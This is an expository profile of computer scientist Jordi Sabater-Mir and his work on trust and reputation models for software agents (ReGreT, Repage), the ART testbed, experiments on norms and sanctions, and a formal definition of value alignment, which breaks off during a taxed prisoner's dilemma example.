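# Jordi Sabater-Mir: career and research on trust, reputation, norms and values in societies of software agents

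## Career, collaborators and the problem of trust among software agents

Jordi Sabater-Mir is a computer scientist who studies trust, reputation and social behaviour in groups of interacting computer programs. He is a tenured scientist at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA), which the Spanish National Research Council (CSIC) runs in Bellaterra, near Barcelona. His current institute profile lists five research areas: cognitive agents and their architectures, agent-based simulation, computational models of trust and reputation, recommender systems, and AI in education. He worked on trust and reputation first, and most of his best-known work is on those subjects, nearly all of it done with collaborators.

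### Why programs need to trust one another

In this field, an agent is a program that perceives its surroundings and chooses its own actions to pursue goals. When many agents interact and no single program controls them all, they form a multi-agent system, or agent society. Koster, one of Sabater-Mir's doctoral students, points out in *Trust Alignment and Adaptation* (2012) that a swarm of agents with identical beliefs and desires can do without trust. Trust becomes a problem when agents have conflicting goals and still have to cooperate or negotiate.

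A software agent might have to buy printing paper for its owner in an online market. Several sellers offer it, but the buyer has never dealt with any of them, and a different company wrote each program. The market is open, so anyone's agent may join, and the buyer cannot inspect the sellers' intentions.

Another of his students, Pinyol Catadau (2011), in *Milking the Reputation Cow*, describes three kinds of protection for such a buyer. Cryptography and digital signatures can establish who sent an offer and that nobody altered it, but not anything about the paper itself. A central authority can watch the market and punish a seller that breaks a rule, for instance by failing to deliver. This gives strong control, but everything must pass through a hub that can check only what the rules define, and whether the paper was good enough depends on what this buyer wanted it for. The third protection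 is social. Agents keep track of one another and stop dealing with those that disappoint them. Pinyol treats the three as complementary because each covers a different sort of problem.

Trust among software agents is one agent's estimate of how another will behave, which it uses to decide whether to rely on that other agent. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir (2011) emphasize the decision, following the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi, who holds that trust implies a decision to rely on someone. Reputation, loosely, is what the rest of the society reports or says about an agent. ReGreT and Repage, the two models that Sabater-Mir helped to build, define it more precisely, each in its own way. Agents need trust for much more than shopping. Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings (2004), in *Trust in multi-agent systems*, call it a fundamental concern in large open distributed systems generally, and Koster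 names autonomous vehicles, sensor networks and the smart electricity grid among the applications.

In the published version of his doctoral thesis, *Trust and reputation for agent societies*, Sabater i Mir (2003) classifies the sources an agent such as the buyer could use to form its estimate. Direct experience is the most reliable, but the buyer has none. Reports from other agents, which he calls witness information, are usually the most plentiful, but witnesses may hide or distort what they know for their own benefit. An agent can also look at social relations, such as who works or competes with whom, and at the role each agent plays. In a few models, agents also judge a stranger by the group it belongs to. Sabater i Mir calls this prejudice, and notes that the word loses most of its ethical connotations when the members of the group are programs.

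An estimate of trust, whatever its source, holds only for a certain kind of task. For example, a doctor whose prescriptions deserve trust may be a poor judge of wine. It also matters whose estimate it is. Auction sites publish a single score for each seller, which suits markets so large that the same two parties seldom meet twice. But one buyer may accept what another finds intolerable. For small and medium-sized societies, where agents meet often, Sabater i Mir recommends models in which each agent forms its own view.

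An estimate of this kind still has to lead to an action. Many researchers in the field use BDI agents, whose reasoning works on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. The words are technical. A belief is a stored statement about the world, often with a probability; a desire is a state that the agent's design marks as worth reaching or avoiding, with a degree between 0 and 1; an intention is a goal to which the agent commits itself. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir, in *Metareasoning and Social Evaluations in Cognitive Agents*, describe one way to get from the first two to the third. The agent multiplies the degree of a desire by the probability that a given action will fulfil it, which yields an expected satisfaction, δ⁺. It does the same for the unwanted results of that action and adds them up to δ⁻. Leaving aside the cost of acting, the strength of the intention is then

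max(0, δ⁺ − δ⁻),

and the agent carries out the strongest intention it has.

Suppose the buyer wants good paper to degree 0.9 and dislikes late delivery to degree 0.5. It believes that seller A will supply good paper with probability 0.8 and deliver late with probability 0.6. For seller B, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.1. Buying from A scores 0.72 − 0.30 = 0.42, and buying from B scores 0.54 − 0.05 = 0.49, so the agent buys from B even though A's paper is more likely to be good. The arithmetic is simple, but it requires four probabilities that a trust or reputation model has to supply.

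### From Barcelona to Rome and back

Sabater-Mir came to the problem of trust among software agents through hospital work. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (Sabater Mir, 2022), he received an engineering degree in computer science from the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona in July 1997 and a master's in artificial intelligence from the IIIA and the same university in July 1999. From October 1997 to March 2000 he was a research assistant for the IIIA and a health consortium in Mataró. That work led to a multi-agent approach to monitoring prescriptions of restricted antibiotics, which he published with Lluís Godo and four others. From April 2000 to April 2003 he worked on a European project about large multi-agent systems under Dave Robertson of the University of Edinburgh, and spent two months of that time in Edinburgh.

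He wrote his doctoral thesis, *Trust and reputation for agent societies*, alongside that project, under Carles Sierra at the IIIA. Its date is uncertain. His CV dates the doctorate to 28 July 2003, but the computer science bibliography dblp and a library record both date the thesis to 2002. The institute published it as a book in 2003. The book's list of his own publications stops at 2002, which would fit a manuscript from that year but does not establish when the university awarded the degree.

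According to the dates on his CV, he was already in Rome when he received his doctorate. He arrived at the Institute of Cognitive Science and Technology of Italy's National Research Council as a visiting researcher in July 2003, and stayed from November 2003 to October 2005 on a Marie Curie fellowship, a European Union grant for researchers who move between countries. The profile *Jordi Sabater Mir*, on the site of the Rome laboratory LABSS, also records the fellowship. He then taught artificial intelligence and the programming language Prolog at the Universitat de Lleida for three months. In February 2006 he returned to the IIIA on a Ramón y Cajal contract, a fixed-term post funded by the Spanish government, and on 19 July 2008 he became a tenured scientist there.

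### Collaborators and doctoral students

Sierra was Sabater-Mir's first long-term collaborator. They published ReGreT in 2001 and 2002, and a review of existing trust and reputation models in 2005. In his foreword to the 2003 book, Sierra singles out the mixture of sociology and utility theory and connects it with his student's interest in music and culture.

In the second half of his thesis, which gets less attention, Sabater-Mir extended work by Sierra, Simon Parsons and Nicholas Jennings on multi-context systems, a way of building an agent from separate compartments, each with its own logic. Explicit rules carry conclusions from one compartment to another, so a designer can add a reputation model to an agent without rewriting the rest of it. Pinyol and Koster later specified their agents this way.

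In Rome he worked with Rosaria Conte, who coordinated the fellowship, and with Mario Paolucci. In 2002 the two had published a cognitive theory of reputation, which describes what an agent must believe, and about whom, for reputation to exist and spread. Koster cites one of their simulations, in which a society gained far more when its members could spread reputation than when they could judge only from direct experience. With Sabater-Mir they turned the theory into a model called Repage. Paolucci then coordinated eRep, a European project on reputation that ran from April 2006 to March 2009. Sabater-Mir was the main researcher in Barcelona, and the project had other partners in Bayreuth and Groningen. Conte also took part in the later experiments on punishment and norms.

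The stay in Rome changed the direction of his work. ReGreT is a mathematical model with social elements, whereas most of his work on reputation after 2005 starts from the agent's beliefs. In the foreword to Pinyol's book in 2011, he wrote that the literature on computational reputation had paid "very little attention" to what social scientists already knew, and that where others had borrowed a social theory, it was often hard to recognise in the finished system.

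Isaac Pinyol, who completed his doctorate in 2010, studied how agents use reputation information. He observed that most models produce an evaluation but do not specify how it should affect a decision or when an agent should share it. He therefore connected Repage to a BDI agent and designed a protocol that lets one agent ask another to justify its evaluation. The listener can then judge the reasons against its own knowledge instead of relying on the speaker's claims about how reliable they are.

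Daniel Villatoro's 2011 thesis dealt with social norms. Andrew Koster's 2012 thesis, which Sabater-Mir supervised with Marco Schorlemmer, returned to the problem with witnesses. Even an honest witness may be of little use, because agents compute trust differently. Koster, Sabater-Mir and Schorlemmer write in *Talking about Trust in Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Systems* that evaluations based on different principles are meaningless to the receiver without some form of alignment.

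"Trust alignment" here means translating one agent's ratings into terms another can use. Suppose two agents have bought from the same sellers, and one gives low marks for late delivery while the other judges only the goods. If the first sends its marks with a description of the purchases behind them, the second can compare them with its own marks for the same sellers and learn the rule that the first agent's low marks for lateness are not evidence of bad goods. It can then convert the first agent's marks for sellers it has never met. Koster used a machine-learning algorithm to find such rules. In his tests the method did better than earlier ones and coped well with a good deal of lying, though alignment became harder as the two trust models grew more complex relative to each other. The method also requires shared experience, which newcomers lack. In his alternative, trust adaptation, the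 two agents argue about their goals and priorities until the adviser can recompute its recommendation from the other's point of view.

### A common test: the ART testbed

Koster could compare his method with others because he ran them all in one setting. A decade earlier that was rare. Sabater i Mir complained in his thesis that "virtually every author uses a different test-bed", so nobody could say which model was better. He had built his own simulated market to test ReGreT, but this did not solve the problem. In 2004 he presented a workshop paper on a common testbed, and the following year he and nine others published *A Specification of the Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) Testbed* (Fullam, Klos, Muller and colleagues, 2005). They wanted both a competition with objective measures and a set of tools for repeatable experiments.

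In the ART game, agents are art appraisers whose clients ask them what paintings are worth. Each agent has hidden strengths and weaknesses that determine how accurate its appraisals of each kind of painting tend to be. For paintings outside its expertise, an agent can buy opinions from its competitors, and it can also pay for information about how good those competitors are. Both the opinions and the information may be lies. The agent then decides how much weight to give each opinion in its final appraisal.

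The competition ranks agents by their earnings. According to Sukthankar's lecture slides, a client pays $100 for an appraisal, an opinion costs $10 and an answer about reputation costs $1. Ten opinions would use up the whole fee, but a much cheaper reputation check might save an agent from buying an opinion. Agents that appraise more accurately than their rivals get more clients in the next round. Nobody knows in advance how many rounds there will be, so planning to cheat at the end is risky.

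Sabater-Mir helped to organise the three international competitions, held at AAMAS, the main conference on multi-agent systems, in Hakodate in 2006, Hawaii in 2007 and Estoril in 2008, along with Spanish national rounds in Madrid and Valencia. The game gave researchers a common measure, but an agent's score depended on who else was playing. An agent called IAM won in 2006. Researchers later replayed that year's game several times, replacing the lowest earner after each run with a copy of the highest. IAM won the first run, earning 114,753 against 90,699 for the last-placed agent. A competitor, joey, won the next four, by which time copies of joey had replaced every other agent. A trust model that earns most among varied rivals may therefore do badly once the rivals change. Sabater-Mir kept working on the question in a 2008 analysis of the testbed with Mario Gómez, Javier Carbó and Guillaume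 Muller, and in a 2013 paper on better ways to evaluate trust models.

### Offices, uHelp and citations

Sabater-Mir co-organised the yearly workshop on trust in agent societies from 2004 to 2012, led the working group on trust in a European research network on "agreement technologies", and was president of the European Association for Multi-Agent Systems from 2013 to 2015. In 2016, he and seven others registered uHelp, software that helps members of a mutual-help community find volunteers among themselves. The bibliography page *Jordi Sabater-Mir* lists papers on uHelp from 2012 and 2023.

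At the end of 2022, Sabater Mir reported 117 publications. From Google Scholar, he reported 6,589 citations, only 1,068 of them from 2018 or later, and an h-index of 29, meaning that 29 of his publications had at least 29 citations each.

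## Two models of reputation: ReGreT and Repage

ReGreT gives an agent one number for how far to trust a partner in a given respect and another for how reliable that number is. With Repage, an agent keeps its own evaluation of a partner separate from the one it believes is generally circulating.

### ReGreT: from transactions to trust

ReGreT starts from outcomes, which are records of what two agents agreed and what then happened. In their first paper on the model, *REGRET* (2001), Sabater and Sierra give the example of a buyer who agrees to pay 2000 for delivery on 10 February and expects goods of quality A. The goods arrive on 15 February at the agreed price, but are of quality C. Only the buyer had the expectation about quality, so the seller's record of the sale may not include it.

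The buyer rates each aspect of the outcome from −1 to 1, according to how much better or worse the result was for it than what it was promised. The same five-day delay may be a disaster for one buyer and hardly matter to another. Direct trust is a weighted average of these ratings in which recent ones count more:

DT = Σ ρᵢ · Wᵢ, with ρᵢ = tᵢ / Σ tⱼ

Here Wᵢ is the rating of transaction i and tᵢ is the time it took place. Sabater and Sierra offer this time weighting as a simple example, and a designer can choose another.

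Suppose a buyer has bought paper from the same seller at times 2, 6 and 8, and rated its quality −0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. With weights of 0.125, 0.375 and 0.5, direct trust is 0.5. A plain average would be 0.27, because it counts the bad first purchase as heavily as the good latest one.

Three purchases are little evidence, so in his thesis Sabater i Mir attaches a reliability to direct trust, calculated as the product of two factors. The first grows with the number of transactions n, as sin(πn / (2·itm)), until n reaches a ceiling he calls the intimate level of interactions (itm). Transactions beyond the ceiling don't increase this factor. The second factor is 1 minus the average distance of the ratings from DT, using the same time weights. If the ceiling is ten transactions, the factors in the example are 0.45 and 0.7, and the reliability is about 0.32. The 2001 paper added the two factors instead.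 Multiplying them is stricter because a seller with a long but erratic record can no longer score well on length alone.

### Whom to ask, and whom to believe

The buyer needs witnesses because it has so little experience of its own. Asking every agent would take many queries and would also be misleading, because ten agents that constantly trade with one another may be repeating the same information. ReGreT therefore draws a graph of the agents that have dealt with the seller and picks out those whose removal would split a connected group in two. If a group has no such member, ReGreT picks the one with the most connections. The buyer questions only the agents picked.

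It then has to decide how much to believe each witness. One method applies fuzzy rules to social relations. These rules use overlapping labels such as "low" and "high" instead of sharp thresholds. If a witness cooperates closely with the seller, its credibility is very low, since it is probably biased in the seller's favor. A strong rivalry with the seller also makes its credibility very low. A witness with no relation to either side gets high credibility. Sabater i Mir wrote these rules by hand from common sense and deliberately made most of them pessimistic.

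The other method compares what the witness said in the past with what the buyer later found out for itself. ReGreT counts a comparison only when both judgments were reliable enough, meaning that the witness's stated reliability multiplied by the reliability of the buyer's own direct trust exceeds 0.5. A witness that admitted it was unsure therefore does not lose credibility for being wrong. When both methods give a result, ReGreT weights the track record by its reliability and gives the remaining weight to the social estimate. If neither does, credibility defaults to 0.5.

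ReGreT calculates witness reputation by averaging the witnesses' reports, weighting each by that witness's share of the total credibility. If one witness with credibility 0.9 rates the seller's quality at −0.4, and another with credibility 0.3 rates it at 0.8, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so witness reputation is −0.1. ReGreT calculates the reliability of this figure by taking the lower of each witness's credibility and stated confidence, then averaging the results with the same weights. If the witnesses state confidences of 0.8 and 0.9, the reliability is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.3, or about 0.68.

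Two further kinds of reputation don't require reports about the seller. Neighbourhood reputation comes from the seller's associates. If a firm that cooperates with the seller sells good paper, the buyer presumes that the seller does too. Sabater i Mir defends this use of prejudice among programs, arguing that it gives agents a reason to avoid cheats as partners. System reputation comes from a table of roles and groups. In his example, agents of company A initially rate any seller from company B at −0.8 for quality.

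ReGreT fills in the overall reputation, R, in a fixed order. Witness reputation gets a weight equal to its reliability, neighbourhood reputation takes what it can of the remainder, then system reputation, and a default value gets whatever is left. The final step has the same form:

Trust = DTRL · DT + (1 − DTRL) · R

where DTRL is the reliability of direct trust. If the buyer in the example knows nothing about the seller's associates or group, and its default is 0, R is about −0.07. Trust in the seller's quality is then 0.32 × 0.5 + 0.68 × (−0.07), or roughly 0.11. The buyer's own favourable experience is still too thin to carry much weight.

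All of this concerns one aspect of behaviour. To judge whether someone is a good seller, the agent adds up its ratings of several aspects, using its own weights. The 2001 paper gives delivery a weight of 0.2, price 0.2 and quality 0.6. If the buyer trusts the seller to degree 0.6 on delivery, 0.5 on price and much less on quality, the total is 0.29. With equal weights, the same ratings would give 0.40.

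### How ReGreT did in tests

Sabater and Sierra ran two simulations in the 2001 paper. The first repeated an earlier experiment on a trader who builds up a good name and then exploits it. On a scale from 0 to 3000, the trader earns a reputation of 2400 over 66 transactions, then behaves like a trader with a reputation of 720 for the next 134. ReGreT detected the change quickly, about as well as an existing model called Sporas, while the averaging method of Amazon's auction site reacted more slowly. ReGreT reacted quickly because it used only the last 20 ratings, and its social part played no role.

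The second simulation did test the social part. Four travellers made 45 trips, each time choosing among three agencies drawn at random from 36. Each of four tour operators had nine agencies. A "novice" judged an agency only by its own trips with that agency, whereas an "informed" traveller gave equal weight to its trips with the same operator's other agencies. As controls, a third traveller chose at random and a fourth chose after seeing the results. The informed traveller improved faster than the novice and came closer to the best possible choices.

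The set-up favoured that result because an agency's operator perfectly predicted its quality. Two operators had only good agencies and the other two had only bad ones. With 45 trips among 36 agencies, the novice also had few chances to use what it had learned about any one of them. Sabater and Sierra wrote that more experiments were needed before anyone could generalise.

They extended the social analysis in 2002, in *Reputation and social network analysis in multi-agent systems*. In *Evaluating The Regret System*, Sabater (2004) then reported tests of different features of the model in SuppWorld, the market he had built for the thesis. SuppWorld is a supply chain in which buyers move from seller to seller and question one another while they queue. He designed it so that an agent that normally lies will tell the truth to an agent it cooperates with. ReGreT's rules about credibility assume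 that social relations affect honesty in roughly this way. Agents in SuppWorld can detect trade relations, but the experimenter has to tell them who cooperates and who competes. The thesis leaves open how an agent in a real market would get this information, and much of ReGreT's advantage over simpler models depends on having it.

### Image and reputation

Repage addresses a different problem with earlier models of reputation, which Sabater, Paolucci and Conte (2006) argue had overlooked what kind of belief a reputation is. They build on Conte and Paolucci's 2002 theory, in which an image is an agent's own belief that someone is good or bad by some standard, for example as a seller. A reputation is a belief about a belief, namely that a certain evaluation of the seller is going around. An agent can therefore accept that a seller has a bad name without accepting that the seller is bad.

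The theory places two easily confused notions between these two, shared evaluation and shared voice. In a shared evaluation, the agent believes that certain known individuals hold the same opinion of the seller. For example, Anna, Marc and Pau might each tell it "I think this seller is bad". The agent may well adopt their opinion, especially if it regards the three as good informers. In a shared voice, each of them instead says "people say this seller is bad", and the agent believes only that these three will confirm that the talk exists. A shared voice becomes a reputation in the full sense when the agent attributes it to the group at large rather than to particular people.

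The distinction matters because a speaker who passes on an image vouches for it, while one who passes on a reputation vouches only for the existence of the rumour and takes no responsibility for what follows if it is false. A reputation can therefore spread through a population in which most members do not believe it. Sabater and colleagues also observe that anyone who wants to damage a rival's name with a lie should present it as hearsay.

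They see the distinction as a way to avoid two problems, since it lets an agent pass on a reputation without believing it. If agents repeated only what they had come to believe, information would soon stop circulating, and if they believed everything they heard, they would no longer be judging for themselves.

### How Repage represents an evaluation

Repage represents an evaluation as five weights that add up to 1, for very bad, bad, neutral, good and very good, because people do not tell one another that a seller is "0.234 good". A separate number gives the strength of the belief, so an agent can hold a strong belief that a seller is moderately good, or a weak belief that it is very good. The strength of a belief from direct experience is proportional to what the agent had at stake, which in a market is the price.

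To combine evaluations, Repage multiplies the weights level by level and then divides by the total so that they add up to 1 again:

wᵢ = Πⱼ wᵢʲ / Σₖ Πⱼ wₖʲ

where wᵢʲ is the weight that evaluation j gives to level i. Two reports of {0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2} combine to about {0.04, 0.04, 0.15, 0.62, 0.15}. Agreement makes the verdict sharper, whereas an average would have left it as it was. A completely flat evaluation, with 0.2 at every level, changes nothing when it combines with another, which is what one would want from a report with no information in it.

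Plain multiplication fails if one report gives zero to every level that another supports. Repage avoids this by first moving each evaluation towards the flat one, moving it further when the belief is weaker. Because each agreeing report sharpens the result, several informers who repeat one story can still produce unwarranted confidence. ReGreT addresses this problem by choosing its witnesses from separate groups, but the 2006 paper describes no equivalent step.

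Repage also reduces the strength of reports from poor sources, without changing their content. It multiplies a report's strength by the sum of (i − 1)·wᵢ over the five levels, divided by 5, where the wᵢ are the weights in the agent's image of the informer. An informer rated {0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 0} scores 0.2 + 0.4 + 1.8 = 2.4, and 2.4/5 is 0.48, so its reports keep 48% of their strength. Oddly, even a perfect informer, with all its weight on "very good", scores 4/5, so its reports lose a fifth of their strength. Dividing by 4 instead would keep those reports at full strength.

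### From a contract to a cognitive dissonance

Repage stores its beliefs in a memory with five levels, in which each level draws on those below it.

| Level | Contents | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract, fulfilment, communication | The agent's dealings and the messages it receives |
| 2 | Outcome, valued information | A contract set against its fulfilment; a communication scaled by the image of its informer |
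| 3 | Shared evaluation, shared voice | Images that informers report; reputations that informers report |
| 4 | Image, reputation, confirmation | Outcomes and shared evaluations; shared voices; a report set against the agent's own image |
| 5 | Cognitive dissonance, certainty | Serious contradictions between beliefs about the same target; full reliance on a belief |

An image or reputation on the fourth level starts as a "candidate" and becomes a full one only when its strength passes a threshold. The agent uses a confirmation to judge how good an informer's earlier report was, and changes its image of that informer accordingly. A confirmation usually has less weight than an outcome because it compares one opinion with another.

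Small inference units called detectors use beliefs at one level to create beliefs at the next. Each responds to certain kinds of belief. When a contract and its fulfilment appear in memory, for example, one detector creates an outcome, which may trigger the detector for images, and so on up the levels. The detectors also record which beliefs depend on which others, so if the agent later learns that an informer is unreliable, every belief based on that informer's reports changes accordingly. Built-in biases adjust the strength of beliefs, giving more weight to bad news than to good news and more to direct experience than to hearsay.

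The analyzer looks for ways to improve what is in memory. If two beliefs about the same seller contradict each other badly enough to form a cognitive dissonance, the analyzer may suggest asking another informer or making a small purchase. The agent's planner, the component that chooses actions, then decides whether the information is worth getting. In ReGreT, an agent can use a reliability figure to recognize weak evidence, but no component proposes what to do about it.

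### The two models on the same evidence

Sabater and colleagues end the 2006 paper by comparing how Repage and ReGreT handle two situations that a buyer faces. In the first, an informer tells the buyer that it has a very good image of a certain seller. The buyer does not know the informer and uses a low default image of it, so the candidate image of the seller is nearly flat. Six other agents then give their opinions of the informer, three good and three bad, and the buyer remains uncertain. The buyer makes a low-risk purchase, which goes well, and the candidate image becomes a full, positive image.

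This also confirms the informer's original report. The buyer's image of the informer improves, which strengthens the report and, through it, the image of the seller. Repage stops the loop once the changes become small. Sabater and colleagues consider this feedback a necessary part of the model, though it means a single good purchase supports the seller's image twice, directly and through the informer.

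ReGreT reaches very similar final numbers in this situation, as Sabater and colleagues acknowledge. They say the models differ internally, because Repage keeps the intermediate beliefs, so an agent can trace where a result came from and reason about it.

The models differ in the second situation, where the buyer has had a couple of good transactions with the seller and then four informers report that the seller's reputation is bad. An agent with Repage now has a good image and a bad reputation of the same seller, and the two do not conflict. It does not lower its rating of the informers either, because they never said that they believed the rumour. ReGreT separates direct trust from witness reputation, but it puts both reported opinions and reported rumours in witness reputation, and the trust formula then merges everything. Suppose the buyer rated both purchases 0.8, and fully credible witnesses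 put the reputation at −0.6. With a ceiling of ten transactions, direct trust has a reliability of 0.31, and overall trust is about −0.17. A rumour that perhaps none of the four informers believed would make the buyer distrust a seller that had served it well both times.

### Whether the complexity was worth it

These two situations are worked examples and do not measure whether buyers with Repage get better goods. Sabater and colleagues listed a comparison with a purely image-based system among the experiments still to be done. The European project eRep continued this line of work. In *Grounding Reputation Experiments. A Replication of a Simple Market with Image Exchange* (2007), Di Salvatore, Pinyol and colleagues began with a market in which agents exchange images. In *Beyond Accuracy. Reputation for Partner Selection with Lies and Retaliation* (2008), Pinyol, Paolucci and colleagues studied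 a harder case, in which informers may lie and agents may retaliate. The theory suggests that retaliation should matter because an agent can be held responsible for giving its own bad opinion of a seller, but is partly protected if it passes on a rumour.

A related simulation compared the average quality of the goods that buyers obtained in two markets, one where agents exchanged only images and one where they could also pass on reputations they had not checked. The market with reputation did better when information was uncertain. This result supports the distinction between image and reputation, but not necessarily every part of Repage, since a much simpler program could also label each message as opinion or hearsay.

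Sabater i Mir had already answered the objection about complexity in his thesis. He conceded that the electronic markets of the time were too simple to need all of ReGreT, but he expected more complex ones to become common soon. Meanwhile, designers could switch off the parts a market did not need. Pinyol similarly holds that simpler models can suffice for simple applications, but that socially complex societies need more sophisticated ones. The two situations in the 2006 paper fit this view. ReGreT reached much the same result as Repage when informers gave only their own opinions, but it had no way to distinguish rumours from opinions.

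Repage's biases and its analyzer's rules were fixed, and Sabater-Mir and his colleagues wanted agents to learn, for instance, to give hearsay more weight where it had always proved accurate. According to eRep's *Publishable Final Activity Report* (2009), Sabater-Mir and Paolucci published an improved version of the module in 2007, in a paper on how to represent and combine social evaluations. Sabater-Mir, Pinyol and Guifré Cuní also developed a common vocabulary for comparing reputation models as part of the project.

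## Norms, punishment and a formal definition of value alignment

The threat of a bad reputation works as an informal sanction, but which behaviour deserves a bad reputation depends on a society's norms. Sabater-Mir took up the study of norms after his return from Rome. By his own account, he coordinated a CSIC project from September 2008 to February 2011 on how societies produce social norms through self-organisation and social control.

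He did much of this work with Daniel Villatoro, whose master's thesis on norms in a simulated society he had supervised. *Of Social Norms and Sanctioning* (Villatoro, Sen and Sabater-Mir, 2010) deals with norms that arise as agents interact, without a central authority to impose them. In his doctoral thesis, *Social Norms for Self-Policing Multi-agent Systems and Virtual Societies* (Villatoro Segura, 2011), Villatoro studied the conditions that help an existing norm take hold. A summary of the project, *Self-Organization in Decentralized Agent Societies through Social Norms* (Villatoro, 2011), distinguishes conventional norms from essential ones. A conventional norm fixes one of several equally good options, such as which side of the road to drive on. Under an essential norm, people give up something for the good of the group, for example by not overfishing a shared lake. The doctoral thesis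 was chosen from eight nominees for the 2011 Victor Lesser Distinguished Dissertation Award, given by IFAAMAS, the foundation behind the AAMAS conferences.

Essential norms are hard to maintain because agents gain by breaking them. Punishment can change that, but it only imposes a cost on the offender. Villatoro, Giulia Andrighetto, Rosaria Conte and Sabater-Mir therefore distinguished it from what they call a sanction, which also communicates the norm. In the simulations of Villatoro et al. (2011), in *Dynamic Sanctioning for Robust and Cost-Efficient Norm Compliance*, sanctions produced more cooperation than punishment at a lower cost, and the population coped better with sudden changes. However, the researchers had designed these agents to respond to norms, so the result still had to be tested on people.

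### Punishment with and without a stated norm

*Punish and Voice* (Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues, 2013) reports that test, which the same four researchers carried out with the economists Jordi Brandts and Hector Solaz. They recruited 144 undergraduates at the University of Valencia to play a public goods game for 30 rounds in fixed, anonymous groups of four. In each round, a player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common fund. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping the tokens and sharing in what the others put in. After every round, the players saw what each member of their group had given.

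The first ten and last ten rounds were the same for everyone. In rounds 11 to 20, there were three treatments, with twelve groups in each:

- In the punishment treatment, a player could assign up to ten points to each of the others. A point cost the punisher one token and the target three.
- In the message treatment, players could instead tell the others, at no cost, that "one should contribute X". They filled in the amount and chose one of three reasons: everyone would be better off, it was what one should do, or there would be consequences otherwise.
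- In the sanction treatment, players could do both.

The average contributions, out of 20 tokens, were as follows.

| Rounds | Punishment | Message | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 6.25 | 8.33 | 8.23 |
| 16–20 | 10.65 | 9.90 | 14.46 |
| 21–30 | 3.75 | 5.05 | 9.08 |

Messages alone worked about as well as sanctions in rounds 11 to 15, but then their effect faded. In rounds 16 to 20, the sanction groups gave 46% more than the message groups on these averages, though the figure in the paper is 52%. The two sets of groups had started at almost the same level, so this comparison is fairly reliable.

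The comparison with punishment is less clear. The sanction groups gave 36% more than the punishment groups in rounds 16 to 20, but they had already given 32% more before the treatments began. That early gap could be chance, but it makes the later one weak evidence that sanctions raise contributions more than punishment does. The treatments differed more clearly in how much players punished and in what happened afterwards. Players in the punishment groups punished nearly six times as often as those in the sanction groups, and assigned an average of 1.24 points per member against 0.16. Partly for this reason, net earnings in rounds 11 to 20 were 31% higher in the sanction groups, and only players in those groups earned more than they had in the first ten rounds. Once nobody could punish or send messages, contributions fell in all groups, but the sanction groups still gave more than twice as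 much as the punishment groups.

Andrighetto and colleagues conclude that people learn from norms how to behave, while punishment keeps the norm salient, or prominent in their minds. The sample was small, with twelve groups per treatment, and an overall test of the three treatments in rounds 16 to 20 gives p = 0.07, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. They acknowledge a conflicting result from an earlier experiment by Janssen and colleagues, in which cooperation lasted longer after communication alone than after communication with punishment. Participants in that experiment, however, could talk at length and decide for themselves whether to have fines.

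To explain the behaviour, the team built simulated players with two drives. The individual drive makes an agent repeat actions that have benefited it, and the normative drive grows with the norm's salience, which each agent updates from what it sees and hears. The simulation reproduced the main differences between treatments, although cooperation collapsed faster after round 20 than among the students. These two drives could therefore have produced the students' behaviour, but a different mechanism might also have done so.

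The group later made the setting more realistic by letting players punish those who had punished them. Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners*, compared four treatments in which players could communicate when punishing, when retaliating, at both points or at neither. More recent evidence from another group also suggests that what people infer from punishment matters. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, found that when outsiders received money for punishing, the people they punished then contributed less to others. Alam and Rai argue that the payment makes it harder to infer the punisher's motives and the group's norms from a punishment.

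### Values as preferences between states

The Valencia experiment assumed that contributing was the right norm. In *Value alignment* (2021), based on work first presented in 2019, Carles Sierra, Nardine Osman, Pablo Noriega, Sabater-Mir and Antoni Perelló-Moragues asked how to calculate whether a norm serves a given value. Value alignment is the problem of making autonomous systems behave according to human values. The researchers approached it through norms because norms govern behaviour, and a platform's designer can set its rules even if other people wrote the agents that use it.

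The formal definition of value alignment rests on four assumptions. First, values are part of how an agent reasons and serve as standards that apply across many situations. Second, the worth of a value depends on the outcomes of acting on it, which is a consequentialist view. Third, norms exist to encourage some behaviour and discourage other behaviour by changing the consequences of actions. Fourth, people and programs share a regulated online system in which everyone faces the same state of the world and only permitted actions and events can change it.

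In the formal definition, the world is a set of states, a set of actions, and the transitions between states that those actions cause. A value is a graded preference between states. Prf(s, s′) is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how much a particular agent prefers state s′ to state s with respect to that value. For example, someone who values equality between men and women would give a positive number to a move from unequal to equal pay. A norm changes the transitions. Without taxes, receiving a salary adds all of it to a person's money, but under a 20% income tax the same action leads to a different state, in which only 80% of the salary is added.

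To find how well a norm is aligned with a value, one follows every possible path through the world under that norm and averages the preferences over all the steps:

Algn = Σₚ Σᵢ Prf(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ) / Σₚ length(p)

Here p ranges over the paths, and sᵢ₋₁ and sᵢ are the states before and after step i of a path. A positive score means the norm tends to lead to states the agent prefers. There are usually far too many paths to follow, so Sierra and colleagues randomly sample x paths of l steps each and divide the sum of the preferences by x · l instead. The relative alignment of two norms is the difference between their scores.

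### Taxing the prisoner's dilemma

Their example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma between agents α and β. If both cooperate, each gains 6, and if both defect, each gains 3. If only one defects, the defector gains 9 and the other nothing. The state of the world is the pair (x, y) of their accumulated gains. An agent that cares only about equality has the preference

Prf(s, s′) = |x − y| / max(x, y) − |x′ − y′| / max(x′, y′)

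This is the inequality before the step minus the inequality after it. Sierra and colleagues compare three norms: no tax, a flat tax of one third, and an incremental tax that takes 3 from a gain of 6, 5 from a gain of 9, and nothing from a gain of 0 or 3.

Suppose that both agents cooperate in the first round and only β defects in the second.

| Norm | After round 1 | After round 2 | Preference for round 2 |
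|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | (6, 6) | (6, 15) | 0 − 9/15 = −0.60 |
| Incremental tax | (3, 3) | (3, 7) | 0 − 4/7 = −0.57 |
| Flat tax | (4, 4) | (4, 10) | 0 − 6/10 = −0.60 |

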